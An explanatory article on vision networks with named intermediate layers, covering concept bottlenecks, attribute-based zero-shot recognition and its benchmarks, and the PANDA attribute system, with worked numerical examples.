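# Deep networks with explicit semantic intermediate layers, 2014–2019

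## What a named intermediate layer is

A named intermediate layer is a stage inside a neural network where each number, or each map of numbers, stands for something a person can name, such as whether an animal has stripes, how far away the next car is, or which pixels of an eye scan show fluid. Most networks that work on images have no such stage, but between 2014 and 2019 several research groups built vision networks that did. These networks differed in whether the final answer depended on the named numbers or was only output alongside them, and much of their usefulness depends on this difference.

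Nearly all of these systems used convolutional networks, the standard networks for images at the time. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values. Each layer passes small filters over the output of the layer below and produces a stack of maps, one per filter, with high values wherever that filter's pattern occurs. A filter together with its map is a unit. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a typical progression from edges in the first layer to small arrangements of edges in the second, then to shapes that match parts of familiar objects, then to whole objects. The last layer gives one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's output.

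The network learns its filters in training rather than having engineers write them. Training compares the final scores with the right answer and adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the hundreds of millions, to reduce the error. Because the error depends only on the final scores, nothing in training ties a particular number in a middle layer to "stripes" or "wheel", and the middle layers end up holding whatever mixture of quantities helped.

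Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed in *Network Dissection* that two networks can be equally good at a task even if one has many units that correspond to nameable things and the other has few. They took a scene-classifying version of AlexNet, an early deep network, and applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, which mixed the units together. Write the original network as g(f(x)), where f maps the image x to that layer and g maps the layer to the answer. The rotated layer is Qf(x), and replacing g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation, so the altered network gives the same answer as the original on every image. Yet the number of distinct concepts that single units matched fell by 80%.

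To decide whether a unit matched a concept, Bau and colleagues took the part of each image where the unit was most active and the part that human annotators had marked as, say, a lamp. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the unit's region has 10 pixels, the lamp has 8 and they share 6, the union is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 and the IoU is 6/12 = 0.5. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. Bau and colleagues summed the areas over the whole data set and counted any IoU above 0.04 as a match. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each exceed it if they share 8.

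Ordinary training does produce some units that pass, including a table-lamp detector in a scene classifier. But *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, which did best on this test, only a small fraction of units scored above 0.04, and that a match doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit to represent the concept. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, a common finding according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a unit near the top of the image classifier ResNet50 that is highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. Turning that unit up by hand to get more lipstick would also turn up boar.

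### Attributes, and two systems from 2009

The other approach is to choose the names first and train units to match them. In computer vision, these names were at first mostly attributes. An attribute is a property with an everyday name, such as "striped" or "wears glasses", that a network learns to predict. In *Attributes as Semantic Units between Natural Language and Visual Recognition*, Rohrbach (2016) requires that an attribute exist in both pictures and words, unlike an unnamed feature such as an image gradient or a hidden unit. For example, Rohrbach suggests that most people who had never seen a zebra could recognize one from the description "striped, black and white, similar to a horse". "Concept" is a broader term that covers attributes as well as object parts, materials, tissue types and measurements such as a distance in metres.

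Two systems from 2009 already used attributes to reach their answers, though neither was a deep network. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009), Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling tried to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. They estimated attributes from hand-designed image features, then used a probability rule to find the animal whose known attributes best fitted the estimates. Their dataset has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the distribution page of the Austrian research institute ISTA. The values came from an older psychological study of how strongly people associate properties with animals, and some of the properties, such as "smelly", are not visible. Rohrbach remarks that such an attribute may still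 help because it correlates with things a camera does record, which also means that a unit named "smelly" can only be tracking the animal's appearance.

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, addressed a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They measured pixel intensities, edge strengths and gradient directions in hand-marked regions such as the eyes, nose and mouth. For each of 65 attributes, they trained a classifier on at least 1,000 labelled faces, using at most six of these measurements chosen by a selection procedure. Online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels in a month, for less than $5,000. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 64.49% for "wavy hair" to 95.50% for "color photo". A final classifier then compared the two faces' attribute scores.

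The attribute classifiers got 83.62% of pairs right on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public benchmark, ahead of every earlier method. People got 97.53% right when Kumar and colleagues cropped the same photographs tightly to the face, which is the fair comparison because the system also ignored the background. The group suspected that 65 words would miss part of what distinguishes faces, so they also trained "simile" classifiers, which score how closely, for instance, a mouth resembles that of a particular reference person. The simile classifiers alone reached 84.14%, and the two kinds together reached 85.29%. A list of names includes only what its makers thought to put on it, a problem that recurs in almost every later design.

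End-to-end networks, which learn every step from pixels to answer from the final error, soon overtook both systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave one family of these designs its present name. In it, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trace the belief that a model has to choose between accuracy and understandable concepts to this shift. Attribute layers remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. The designs of 2014 to 2019 reintroduced concepts inside deep networks.

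### Three ways to wire concepts into a network

Write x for the image, y for the answer and c for the list of concept values. To make a unit stand for a concept, engineers collect labels for that concept, reserve a unit for it and add a second error to the training objective, commonly in the form

total error = error in y + λ × error in c,

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. This fixes what the units in c should mean. It does not fix what the network does with them, and there are three main possibilities:

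- a side output, where the network predicts the answer and the concepts separately from shared features (x → y and x → c);
- an extra input, where the last step receives the concepts together with unnamed features of the image (x and c → y);
- a full bottleneck, where the last step receives the concepts and nothing else (x → c → y).

A simple test separates them. Change a value in c by hand, recompute y, and see what happens. Such an edit is an intervention.

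Suppose a network classifies whether a photograph shows a northern cardinal, and c holds a score from 0 to 1 for each of three attributes: red feathers, a crest on the head, and a thick beak. The bird is a cardinal with its crest flattened, and the network's scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. A birdwatcher notices the flattened crest and changes the 0.2 to 1.

In a bottleneck, the last step might be the weighted sum 2 × red + 3 × crest + 2 × beak − 4.5, with a positive result meaning "cardinal". Before the edit, the sum is 1.8 + 0.6 + 1.6 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the network's answer is wrong. The edit raises the crest score from 0.2 to 1, which brings the sum to 1.8 + 3 + 1.6 − 4.5 = 1.9 and makes the answer right. The birdwatcher can also see why the answer changed, because every term in the sum has a name.

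With a side output, the network computes its cardinal score directly from the image features. Suppose the score is −0.5 again. The edit changes the displayed crest value to 1 but leaves the score at −0.5, because no path leads from c to y. The screen now shows a red, crested, thick-beaked bird labeled "not a cardinal". Koh and colleagues point out more generally that a user can't change the answer by editing concepts in an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that engineers add to improve the shared features. These concepts can still be worth including for the better features.

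With the extra input, whether an edit corrects the verdict depends on a number that nobody can interpret. Let the score be 0.5 × red + 1 × crest + 0.5 × beak − 1 + u, where u is the contribution of the unnamed features, here −1.2. The edit raises the score from −1.15 to −0.35, so the verdict stays wrong. If u had been −0.5, the same edit would have raised the score from −0.45 to 0.35 and corrected the verdict. Editing the crest doesn't change u, because the network computed u from the photograph, in which the crest is flattened. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this behaviour in a recent design, in which an edit updates the path through the concepts and leaves the other input at its predicted value.

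That unnamed path around the named layer is a side channel, and it can make the model more accurate. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) explains that a list of concepts seldom contains everything the task needs, and that a side channel can carry the rest. A side channel can also make up for a last step that is too simple. If y is true when exactly one of two concepts holds, the two concepts determine y, but no weighted sum of them can compute it. The danger is that the side channel carries everything. In the extreme case, u encodes the answer, the weights on the concepts shrink to nothing, and editing c has no more effect than it would if c were a side output.

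Debot and Marra measure how much a network relies on its side channel by replacing the channel with a stand-in that does not depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. They found that current side-channel models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on the side channel. A diagram that includes concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network's predictions depend on them.

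A bottleneck passes the editing test by construction, but edits are reliable only if the units track the concepts they are named for. Concept accuracy, which is how often the named values are right, therefore matters as well as task accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right. If the "crest" unit has learned to track a leafy background, for example, the last step has adapted to that signal, and setting the unit to 1 because the bird has a crest gives that step a misleading value. Koh and colleagues expect little from interventions where concept accuracy is low. They add that an edit changes the model's value for a concept, not the concept in the world, so a successful edit does not show that the concept causes the outcome.

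### Average precision and mean IoU

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of concept predictions when a concept is rare. If 5 people in 100 wear a hat, a network that always answers "no hat" is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report average precision, which scores a ranking. They sort the photographs by the network's hat score and, at each photograph that really shows a hat, calculate the share of photographs up to and including that one that show a hat. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the first and third of four photographs show hats, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83, which papers usually write as 83.

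Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores over all attributes or, in image search, over all queries. If average precision is 83 for hats and 50 for glasses, the mAP is 66.5. Ranking a large collection at random gives an average precision roughly equal to the percentage of photographs that have the attribute, so about 5 for the hats above and about 50 for an attribute that half the people have. An average precision of 60 would therefore be impressive for hats but weak for the more common attribute. Some benchmarks also smooth the precision values before averaging, which changes the result slightly.

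For concepts that come as maps, such as road or tissue type, the usual measure is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the IoU averaged over the classes. An IoU of 0.5 for road and 0.7 for trees gives an mIoU of 0.6.

### The nine designs

Most of the nine designs are bottlenecks. Koh and colleagues classify four of them this way: those for program-based question answering, eye disease, image search by text, and street scenes. PANDA, a system that describes people in photographs, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three wirings, because its attributes are its final output and no later step uses them.

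| Design | What has a name | Wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of classes without training images | Attributes of animals and objects | Bottleneck |
| PANDA | Hair, clothing, gender | Attributes are the final answer |
| Face and pedestrian networks | Attributes of faces and pedestrians | Side output |
| Driving and robot control | Road and scene measurements | Bottleneck |
| Captioning and question answering with word layers | Words and attributes that fit the image | Bottleneck or extra input, depending on the system |
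| Question answering by programs | Objects, their properties, program steps | Bottleneck |
| Diagnosis of eye disease | Map of tissue types | Bottleneck |
| Image search by text | A caption and ten questions with answers | Bottleneck |
| Street scenes and landscapes | Parts, materials and other scene concepts | Bottleneck |

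## Recognising unseen classes from predicted attributes

Zero-shot recognition means recognising classes from a description, without any training images of them. In the designs of this period, the description was usually a row in a table with one column per attribute. The system learns what each attribute looks like from photographs of some classes (the seen classes), then uses the rows for the other classes (the unseen classes) to label their photographs. Lampert and colleagues set the task up this way in 2009, with 40 seen and 10 unseen animal classes, and later groups continued to use their table and method for comparison.

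Each photograph is given the attributes listed for its class in the table, which saves a great deal of labelling. The animal table has 4,250 cells, whereas marking every attribute in every photograph would take about 2.6 million judgements. Labelling by class is slightly inaccurate, because a photograph of a dalmatian with its tail out of frame is still labelled "has a tail".

### Direct attribute prediction

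The method of Lampert and colleagues, direct attribute prediction (DAP), trains one classifier per attribute on the seen classes. For a new photograph x, each classifier gives the probability that its attribute is present. DAP then chooses the class c with the largest value of

∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ).

Here aₘᶜ is the table's entry (1 or 0) for class c and attribute m, and p(aₘᶜ | x) is the probability, given photograph x, that the attribute has that value. The denominator, p(aₘᶜ), is how often that value occurs among the seen classes. Dividing by it gives rare values more weight than common ones.

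Suppose the unseen animals are the leopard and the chimpanzee, and the photograph shows a leopard lying on its tail. The numbers below are invented.

| | Spotted | Furry | Has a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of seen classes with the attribute | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability from the photograph | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The leopard's score is 0.7/0.2 × 0.9/0.6 × 0.4/0.8 = 3.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6. The chimpanzee lacks the first and last attributes, so its score is 0.3/0.8 × 0.9/0.6 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.375 × 1.5 × 3 ≈ 1.7. DAP therefore predicts "leopard". "Furry" multiplies both scores by 1.5, so it doesn't affect the choice.

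DAP is a full bottleneck because its formula uses nothing about the photograph except the attribute probabilities. Someone who knows that the animal has a tail can change that attribute's probability from 0.4 to 1, which raises the leopard's score to 6.6 and lowers the chimpanzee's to zero.

The weak point is the multiplication, which treats every attribute as separate evidence. Adding a fourth column, "long tail", with the same four values as "has a tail" makes the hidden tail count twice. The leopard's score falls to 1.3, the chimpanzee's rises to 5.1, and DAP picks the wrong animal. Real tables contain many such overlaps. *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning* (Romera-Paredes and Torr, 2015) gives the example of "terrestrial" and "farm".

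Lampert's hand-designed image features yielded 40.5% accuracy on the ten unseen animals, where guessing gives 10%. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2015) reports 41.0% for DAP with newer hand-designed features and simpler classifiers.

### Deep features

The formula doesn't depend on where the attribute probabilities come from, so researchers could keep DAP and change the image features. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) trained the attribute classifiers on 2,048 numbers per image, taken from near the top of a ResNet, a deep network already trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. DAP's accuracy on 72 unseen types of scene rose from 22.1% to 38.9%. On 50 unseen bird species from the Caltech-UCSD Birds set (CUB), which has 200 species and 312 attributes, it reached 37.5%, compared with the 12.3% that Akata and colleagues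 had got with hand-designed features.

DAP's accuracy on the animals rose from 41.4% to 57.1%, but the second figure is inflated because six of the ten "unseen" animals were among the ImageNet categories that the ResNet had trained on. On ten test animals from outside those categories, DAP got 44.1%. Those ten may also be harder to tell apart, but most of the apparent gain probably came from the overlap. The gain on birds looks genuine, since only one of the 50 test species overlapped and accuracy was slightly higher, at 40.0%, on a selection with no overlap.

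### Compatibility models

DAP trains each attribute classifier without regard to whether the classes come out right. Akata and colleagues reversed the priority. Their model, attribute label embedding (ALE), learns a single score for how well a photograph x and a class y go together:

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y).

θ(x) is the list of image features, φ(y) is the class's row of the attribute table, and W is a grid of learned weights with one line per feature and one column per attribute. Models of this kind are compatibility models. Multiplying from the left, θ(x)ᵀW gives one number per attribute, and the product with φ(y) adds those numbers up, weighted by the class's entries in the table. The model therefore still has a layer with a slot for each attribute, and all the information for the answer passes through it. To recognise an unseen class, the user supplies its row.

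Training adjusts W so that the correct class outscores every other seen class by a margin. The loss penalises ranking a wrong class first more heavily than mistakes further down the ranking, and it has no term for individual attributes.

With the same hand-designed features, ALE reached 48.5% accuracy on the animals and 26.9% on the birds, compared with 41.0% and 12.3% for DAP. About half of ALE's lead on the animals came from using graded table entries, such as the average of ten students' votes on how strongly an animal has an attribute, which don't fit easily into DAP's formula. When Akata and colleagues gave ALE a table of zeros and ones instead, its accuracy fell to 44.6% on the animals and 22.3% on the birds.

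Romera-Paredes and Torr found a version that needs no step-by-step training at all. Put the features of the training photographs in the columns of a matrix X and the attribute rows of the seen classes in the columns of S. Let Y hold the right answers, with 1 where a photograph belongs to a class and −1 where it doesn't. XᵀWS then contains the score of every photograph against every seen class, and the method looks for the W that minimises

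‖XᵀWS − Y‖² + γ‖WS‖² + δ‖XᵀW‖² + γδ‖W‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the classification error. The second keeps classes on a similar scale, so that none wins merely by having large numbers, the third does the same job for photographs, and the last discourages large weights. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

(XXᵀ + γI) W (SSᵀ + δI) = XYSᵀ,

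where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by the two inverses gives the answer in one line:

W = (XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹ XYSᵀ (SSᵀ + δI)⁻¹.

The left-hand side factorises only because the weight on the last penalty is the product of the other two, a condition set out in *Zero-Shot Learning via Category-Specific Visual-Semantic Mapping* (2017). With 2,000 training photographs of animals, the method ran in 4.12 seconds and reached 44.82% accuracy, while an earlier version of Akata's model took more than 11 hours and reached 40.21%. On the dataset's hand-designed features, Romera-Paredes and Torr got 49.3%, compared with 40.5% for DAP.

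### Right class, wrong attributes

Akata and colleagues tested whether the attribute scores inside ALE still predicted the attributes they were named after. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a random photograph with an attribute gets a higher score for it than a random photograph without it, so guessing gives 50%. On the animals, DAP and ALE both averaged 72.7%, though some of ALE's attributes scored below 50%. On the birds, ALE averaged 59.4% and DAP 64.8%, even though ALE was more than twice as good at naming species.

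A model can classify well from inaccurate attribute predictions partly because it combines many of them. If two species differ in 25 attributes and each detector is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote picks the right species about 85% of the time. Real attributes are correlated, so the benefit is smaller, but it helps both DAP and ALE.

Compatibility models can also confuse attributes that always occur together in the seen classes, and more accurate image features don't fix this. With the three attributes from the worked example, spots and tails always occur together if the only seen classes are the dalmatian (spotted, furry, with a tail) and the gorilla (furry, without spots or a tail). Swapping a model's "spotted" and "tail" scores would then leave the total for every seen class unchanged, so the training error would be the same. The swapped model would also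 still separate leopards from chimpanzees, because those two differ in both attributes. The mistake would show only on an animal such as a wolf, which has a tail but no spots and would get a high score for "spotted".

The closed-form solution resolves this ambiguity by making every photograph's attribute scores a weighted sum of the seen classes' rows. With only the dalmatian and the gorilla in the table, "spotted" and "tail" therefore always receive identical scores, and neither score measures the attribute it is named after.

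Morgado and Vasconcelos (2017) state in *Semantically Consistent Regularization for Zero-Shot Recognition* that training on class labels alone constrains the attribute scores only along the directions spanned by the seen classes' attribute vectors. With 85 attributes and 40 seen animals, at least 45 directions are left without supervision, and with 312 attributes and 150 seen birds, at least 162 are. This may explain why Romera-Paredes and Torr's standard method did no better than DAP on a set of everyday objects with 65 attributes and only 20 seen classes. They suspected that the shortage of classes was the cause.

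Akata and colleagues concluded that ALE's attribute classifiers "should still be interpretable". The average on the animals supports that to a degree, but a user can't tell from an average which of the 85 scores to trust. Editing the scores is also harder than in DAP, where a probability of 1 means "certainly present". A compatibility model's attribute scores have no fixed scale, so it is unclear what number a person should enter to indicate a tail.

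### An attribute layer inside the network

ALE and the closed-form method both sit on top of features that somebody else's network has already computed. Morgado and Vasconcelos put the attribute layer inside the network and trained everything together. A standard image network feeds a layer with one unit per attribute, and the class scores are weighted sums of those units. They combined three training goals:

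total error = error in the class + λ × error in the attributes + β × distance between the class weights and the table.

The first two terms are the general recipe for training a named layer. The third, which is new, pulls the weights that connect attributes to each class towards that class's row in the table, without fixing them there. The network becomes a deep version of DAP when λ is very large, a deep compatibility model when λ is zero and β is very large, and an ordinary classifier when both are zero.

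On the animals, using the VGG19 network, the deep version of DAP scored 66.4%, the deep compatibility model 78.0% and the combination 82.8%. On the birds, they scored 39.1%, 57.9% and 59.5%. The animal results have the overlap problem described above, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Morgado and Vasconcelos also tested their explanation. If class labels leave some directions unsupervised, the attribute term should help most where the unseen classes' rows lie furthest outside the span of the seen ones. This distance was 0.12 for a dataset of birds, 0.31 for animals and 0.42 for microscope images of plankton with 35 attributes chosen by an expert. The gain from the attribute term rose in the same order, which fits the theory, though three datasets are not many. The result also gives a practical reason to supervise each attribute directly, even if no one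 needs to interpret the layer. However, Morgado and Vasconcelos reported only class accuracy, so their results don't show how reliably the units in the combined network detect attributes.

### A cleaner benchmark

By 2017 the published numbers had become hard to compare. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, proposed a common test, and the longer study by Xian, Lampert and colleagues extended it to more methods and a new set of animal photographs. The most serious fault they found was that some test classes also appeared in ImageNet. These included six of the ten test animals (chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus) and 7 of the 12 test classes in the everyday-objects set. Every method did better on the overlapping classes. Two methods had also reported accuracy on only 10 unseen scene types, an easier test than the standard 72. On the full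 set, the closed-form method's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 57.3%, even with deep features in place of the older ones.

The group created new splits in which no test class appears among the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They also averaged accuracy over classes so that a class with many photographs would not dominate the result.

Xian and colleagues then used a generalised test. In the old test, every photograph showed an unseen class, and the system chose only among unseen classes. In practice, a photograph may also show a seen class, so the generalised test includes the seen classes among the possible answers. They summarised a method's accuracy on seen classes, s, and on unseen classes, u, with the harmonic mean, H = 2su/(s + u), which is high only if both are high. ALE scored 76.1% on seen animal classes and 16.8% on unseen ones, which gives an ordinary average of 46.5% but a harmonic mean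 of 27.5%.

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Xian and colleagues measured with deep features. The last three columns show the results of the generalised test on the animals.

| Method | Animals, old split | Animals, new split | Birds, new split | Unseen | Seen | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 57.1 | 44.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 16.8 | 76.1 | 27.5 |
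| Closed-form method | 74.7 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 6.6 | 75.6 | 12.1 |

Compatibility models kept a lead of about 14 to 16 points over DAP on clean data, so the overlap hadn't created their advantage. Every method scored poorly on the generalised test. DAP assigned essentially every photograph of an unseen animal to a seen class, probably because its classifiers had learned to reproduce the seen animals' attribute rows, so the nearest row was usually a seen one. A method that models each class as a Gaussian distribution over features did best on the new animal split, at 68.3%, but its harmonic mean on the generalised test was only 3.5.

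Scale was another obstacle. The best method was right 0.96% of the time on about 20,000 ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 used for training. That is far above chance (about 0.005%) but too low to be useful. ImageNet has no attribute table covering that many classes, so in this test they were described with word vectors, lists of numbers computed from how words are used in text.

The benchmark evaluated only class predictions, so a method could rise in the ranking while its attribute scores became meaningless. The published tables would not have shown this.

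### From attribute tables to text

The table had to be filled in by hand, a standing complaint that *Recovering the Missing Link* (2016) calls a major drawback of the approach. One remedy was to keep the attributes and get the entries from text. Rohrbach describes experiments that counted how often an animal's name and an attribute occur together in search-result summaries. This gave an AUC of 76.0% for recognising the ten unseen animals, against 79.2% with the hand-made table. Combining several text sources with a larger set of attributes reached 79.5%.

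The more radical remedy was to drop the attributes. DeViSE, a 2013 system, maps a photograph into a space of word vectors learned from Wikipedia and picks the closest class name. The individual coordinates of these vectors have no names. At the time, this approach needed less manual labelling than attributes but was less accurate. When Akata and colleagues replaced the attribute table in their own model with word vectors, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 32.5% on the animals and from 26.9% to 16.8% on the birds.

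Image-text models removed that penalty by training on far more data. The best known is CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI trained its image and text networks together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a leopard" for each candidate class, and CLIP picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's. CLIP is also a compatibility model, but its φ(y) is a vector computed from text instead of a row of attributes. OpenAI reported 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories without using ImageNet's labelled training images.

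CLIP also loosened the meaning of "unseen". It needs no labelled training set for the task at hand, but it may have seen many captioned examples of the classes. Its hundreds of millions of web pictures are bound to include leopards, for example, so it would fail the condition that Xian and colleagues imposed on the ResNet.

By 2025–2026 that looser sense had become the usual one. Newer image-text models, such as Google's SigLIP 2 (2025), work on the same principle, and general chat models that accept pictures will name an object when asked. People who need to recognise a new class now usually start by writing its name, and attribute tables are used mainly in benchmarks and in models whose intermediate values people want to inspect. A user can still put attributes into a prompt, such as "a spotted cat with a long tail", but CLIP returns one similarity for the whole phrase, so there is no separate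 value for the tail that the user could correct.

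## PANDA: recognising hair, clothing and gender from aligned body parts

Zero-shot systems predict attributes to name a class. Attributes are also useful on their own, for example to search a photo collection for someone wearing a hat. Systems that recognise hair, clothing and gender developed alongside the zero-shot work, and by 2012 they had begun to use deep networks.

### Deep attribute networks

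Chung, Lee and colleagues (2012) predicted attributes with a deep belief network in *Deep Attribute Networks*, and believed theirs was the first attempt of its kind. This early kind of deep model first learns common patterns without labels, here from face patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and then relates the patterns to labels. The network outputs values for 36 face attributes, such as "beard" and "wearing sunglasses". A separate classifier uses only these values to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so the design is a full bottleneck.

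On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the system got 81.73% of pairs right, slightly below the 83.62% that Kumar and colleagues reported in 2009. When Chung and colleagues skipped the attributes and compared the network's features directly, accuracy fell to 71.72%. Using attributes also improved accuracy with two hand-designed image descriptions, from 69.95% to 78.97% for one and from 74.25% to 75.03% for the other. The bottleneck helped here, probably because the attribute labels carry information that "same person" and "different person" labels lack.

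In a test on 20 kinds of object, Chung and colleagues predicted 64 attributes from hand-designed features. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 56.1%, compared with 35.5% for a classifier that used the same features without attributes. Overall accuracy was lower with attributes, at 53.7% against 58.5%. About 40% of the pictures show people, so a classifier that favours "person" does well overall but badly on the class average.

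### Why glasses are hard to recognise

In *PANDA*, Zhang, Paluri and colleagues (2013) set out to recognise attributes in ordinary photographs, where people turn away, sit down or stand behind a table. Faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, by contrast, are cropped and mostly look at the camera. The paper gives the example of glasses, whose wire frame covers very few pixels of a full-length picture and changes in appearance with the angle of the head and with hair that falls across it. A change of pose alters almost every pixel.

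PANDA (Pose Aligned Networks for Deep Attribute modeling) cuts each picture into body parts before any attribute network processes it, so that each network receives one part in roughly one pose. A network trained only on labelled pictures of whole people must learn that a head can appear in many places and at many angles, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that even a dataset as large as ImageNet was too small for that.

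### Poselets

The parts come from poselets. A poselet is a detector for a piece of the body in a particular pose, viewed from a particular side. Bourdev and Malik (2009), in *Poselets*, introduced the idea, and Bourdev, Maji and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting People Using Mutually Consistent Poselet Activations*, simplified the recipe:

1. Annotators mark keypoints, such as the eyes, shoulders and hips, on about 3,800 pictured people.
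2. A program picks a random window on one of these people. It might contain half a face and the left shoulder.
3. The program shifts, rotates and rescales the other people so that their keypoints match those in the window as closely as possible, and keeps the 250 best matches.
4. A linear classifier learns to tell these patches from patches without people, using the directions of edges in each patch.

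Bourdev and colleagues did this for 500 windows and kept the 100 or 200 detectors that together covered the most people. The resulting parts often don't match anatomical ones. Half a face next to a shoulder is distinctive, whereas a forearm is little more than two parallel lines, which appear all over a typical photograph.

Poselets have no names, but each one's training patches show what it detects. A face poselet can respond to the oval of a wheel, and six of the ten strongest responses of a poselet for people seen from behind were wrong. Taking nearby poselets into account reduced those six errors to two.

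*Describing People* (Bourdev, Maji and Malik, 2011) used poselets to recognise attributes and published the 8,000-person dataset on which Zhang and colleagues later tested PANDA. The survey *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2019) describes the 2011 system as three levels of classifiers. The first scores each attribute from each poselet, the second combines those scores for the whole person, and the third uses correlations between attributes. Every value passed between levels therefore had a meaning, such as "long hair, judged from this view of the head". PANDA replaced these readable values with learned features.

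### From patches to attributes

PANDA runs 150 poselets over an image of a person and resizes each detected patch to 64 by 64 pixels. Each poselet has its own small convolutional network, with four stages of convolution and pooling followed by a layer of 576 units. The network then splits into one branch of 128 units per attribute, and each branch outputs a probability.

The network learns all the attributes together. If it gives attribute a the probability pₐ, its error is −log pₐ when the person has the attribute and −log(1 − pₐ) when they don't, and training reduces the sum over the attributes. For example, if a patch shows a person with a hat and no glasses, and the network gives the hat a probability of 0.9 and glasses 0.2, the error is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. Every attribute therefore affects what the 576 shared units learn. Training starts with the patches that the poselets detect most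 confidently and gradually adds the doubtful ones.

Cutting the pictures into patches also multiplies the training data, because each patch is a separate example. In one experiment, pictures of 90,000 people yielded 5.6 million patches.

For the final decision, PANDA discards the branches and keeps the 576 values from each poselet, filling in zeros for any poselet that found nothing. That makes 576 × 150 = 86,400 numbers. PANDA adds features of the whole person from a network trained on ImageNet, since the poselets may miss much of the body. One linear classifier per attribute then computes

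score for attribute a = wₐ₀ · f₀ + Σₚ wₐₚ · fₚ + bₐ,

where f₀ holds the whole-person features, fₚ the 576 features of poselet p, the w's are learned weights and bₐ is a constant.

Anyone can look at one of PANDA's input patches and check that the head detector found a head. Each output score has an everyday name, but the tens of thousands of numbers between the patches and the scores do not. Because each score is a sum, it splits exactly into one contribution per body part. An engineer could therefore find out that a "glasses" score came mostly from the head, but the sum wouldn't show whether the cue was the frame, a shadow or the hairstyle.

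### What the parts contributed

The Berkeley dataset has 4,022 test pictures and nine attributes. Its training half was too small for the part networks, which overfitted badly, so Zhang and colleagues trained them on Attributes 25K, a set of 24,963 people they collected from Facebook. The table shows average precision on the Berkeley test pictures for PANDA and simpler versions of it.

| Version | Glasses | Hat | Jeans | Mean of nine attributes |
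|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the whole person | 30.74 | 57.21 | 60.18 | 58.11 |
| Whole-person features from ImageNet | 31.29 | 55.17 | 81.46 | 67.49 |
| Part networks without whole-person features | 76.25 | 65.55 | 52.52 | 69.15 |
| PANDA | 69.95 | 74.22 | 80.99 | 78.98 |

The best earlier method had a mean of 70.7. The gain has two sources. Parts more than doubled the score for glasses, which is consistent with the argument about small cues. For jeans, the gain came from the whole-person features, and PANDA scored no better than those features alone. Attributes 25K has no labels for jeans, shorts, long trousers or T-shirts, so the part networks were never trained on them. Combining parts with whole-person features lowered the score for glasses by a few points.

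On the Attributes 25K test images, PANDA reached a mean score of 70.74, against 44.97 for the whole-person ImageNet features. For glasses, PANDA scored 72.25 and the whole-person features scored 14.91. Good alignment also mattered. The mean dropped to 61.20 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the poselets with parts from a detector that must place every part somewhere, even when it is hidden.

Even with aligned parts, PANDA scored lower on people in profile. Its mean score on the Berkeley pictures was 80.47 for people with both eyes visible and 73.04 for people in profile, and its score for glasses fell from 77.09 to 37.06. People facing the camera are the most common in the training set, which probably explains part of the drop.

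### Do deeper networks still need parts?

Zhang and colleagues trained PANDA and a whole-person network to recognise gender on 23,500, 45,000 and 90,000 people. PANDA performed better at every size, but the whole-person network improved more with each increase, which suggested that parts might matter less with more data. The researchers wanted a larger dataset to see whether the whole-person network would catch up.

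A better whole-person network had already matched PANDA in 2014. In *Actions and Attributes from Wholes and Parts*, Gkioxari, Girshick and Malik fine-tuned an 8-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, continuing its training on the attribute task. Without any parts, it scored 79.1 on the Berkeley pictures, against 79.0 for PANDA. Zhang's whole-person features came from a similar network trained only on ImageNet. Gkioxari and colleagues concluded that most of PANDA's apparent gain from parts reflected this weak baseline.

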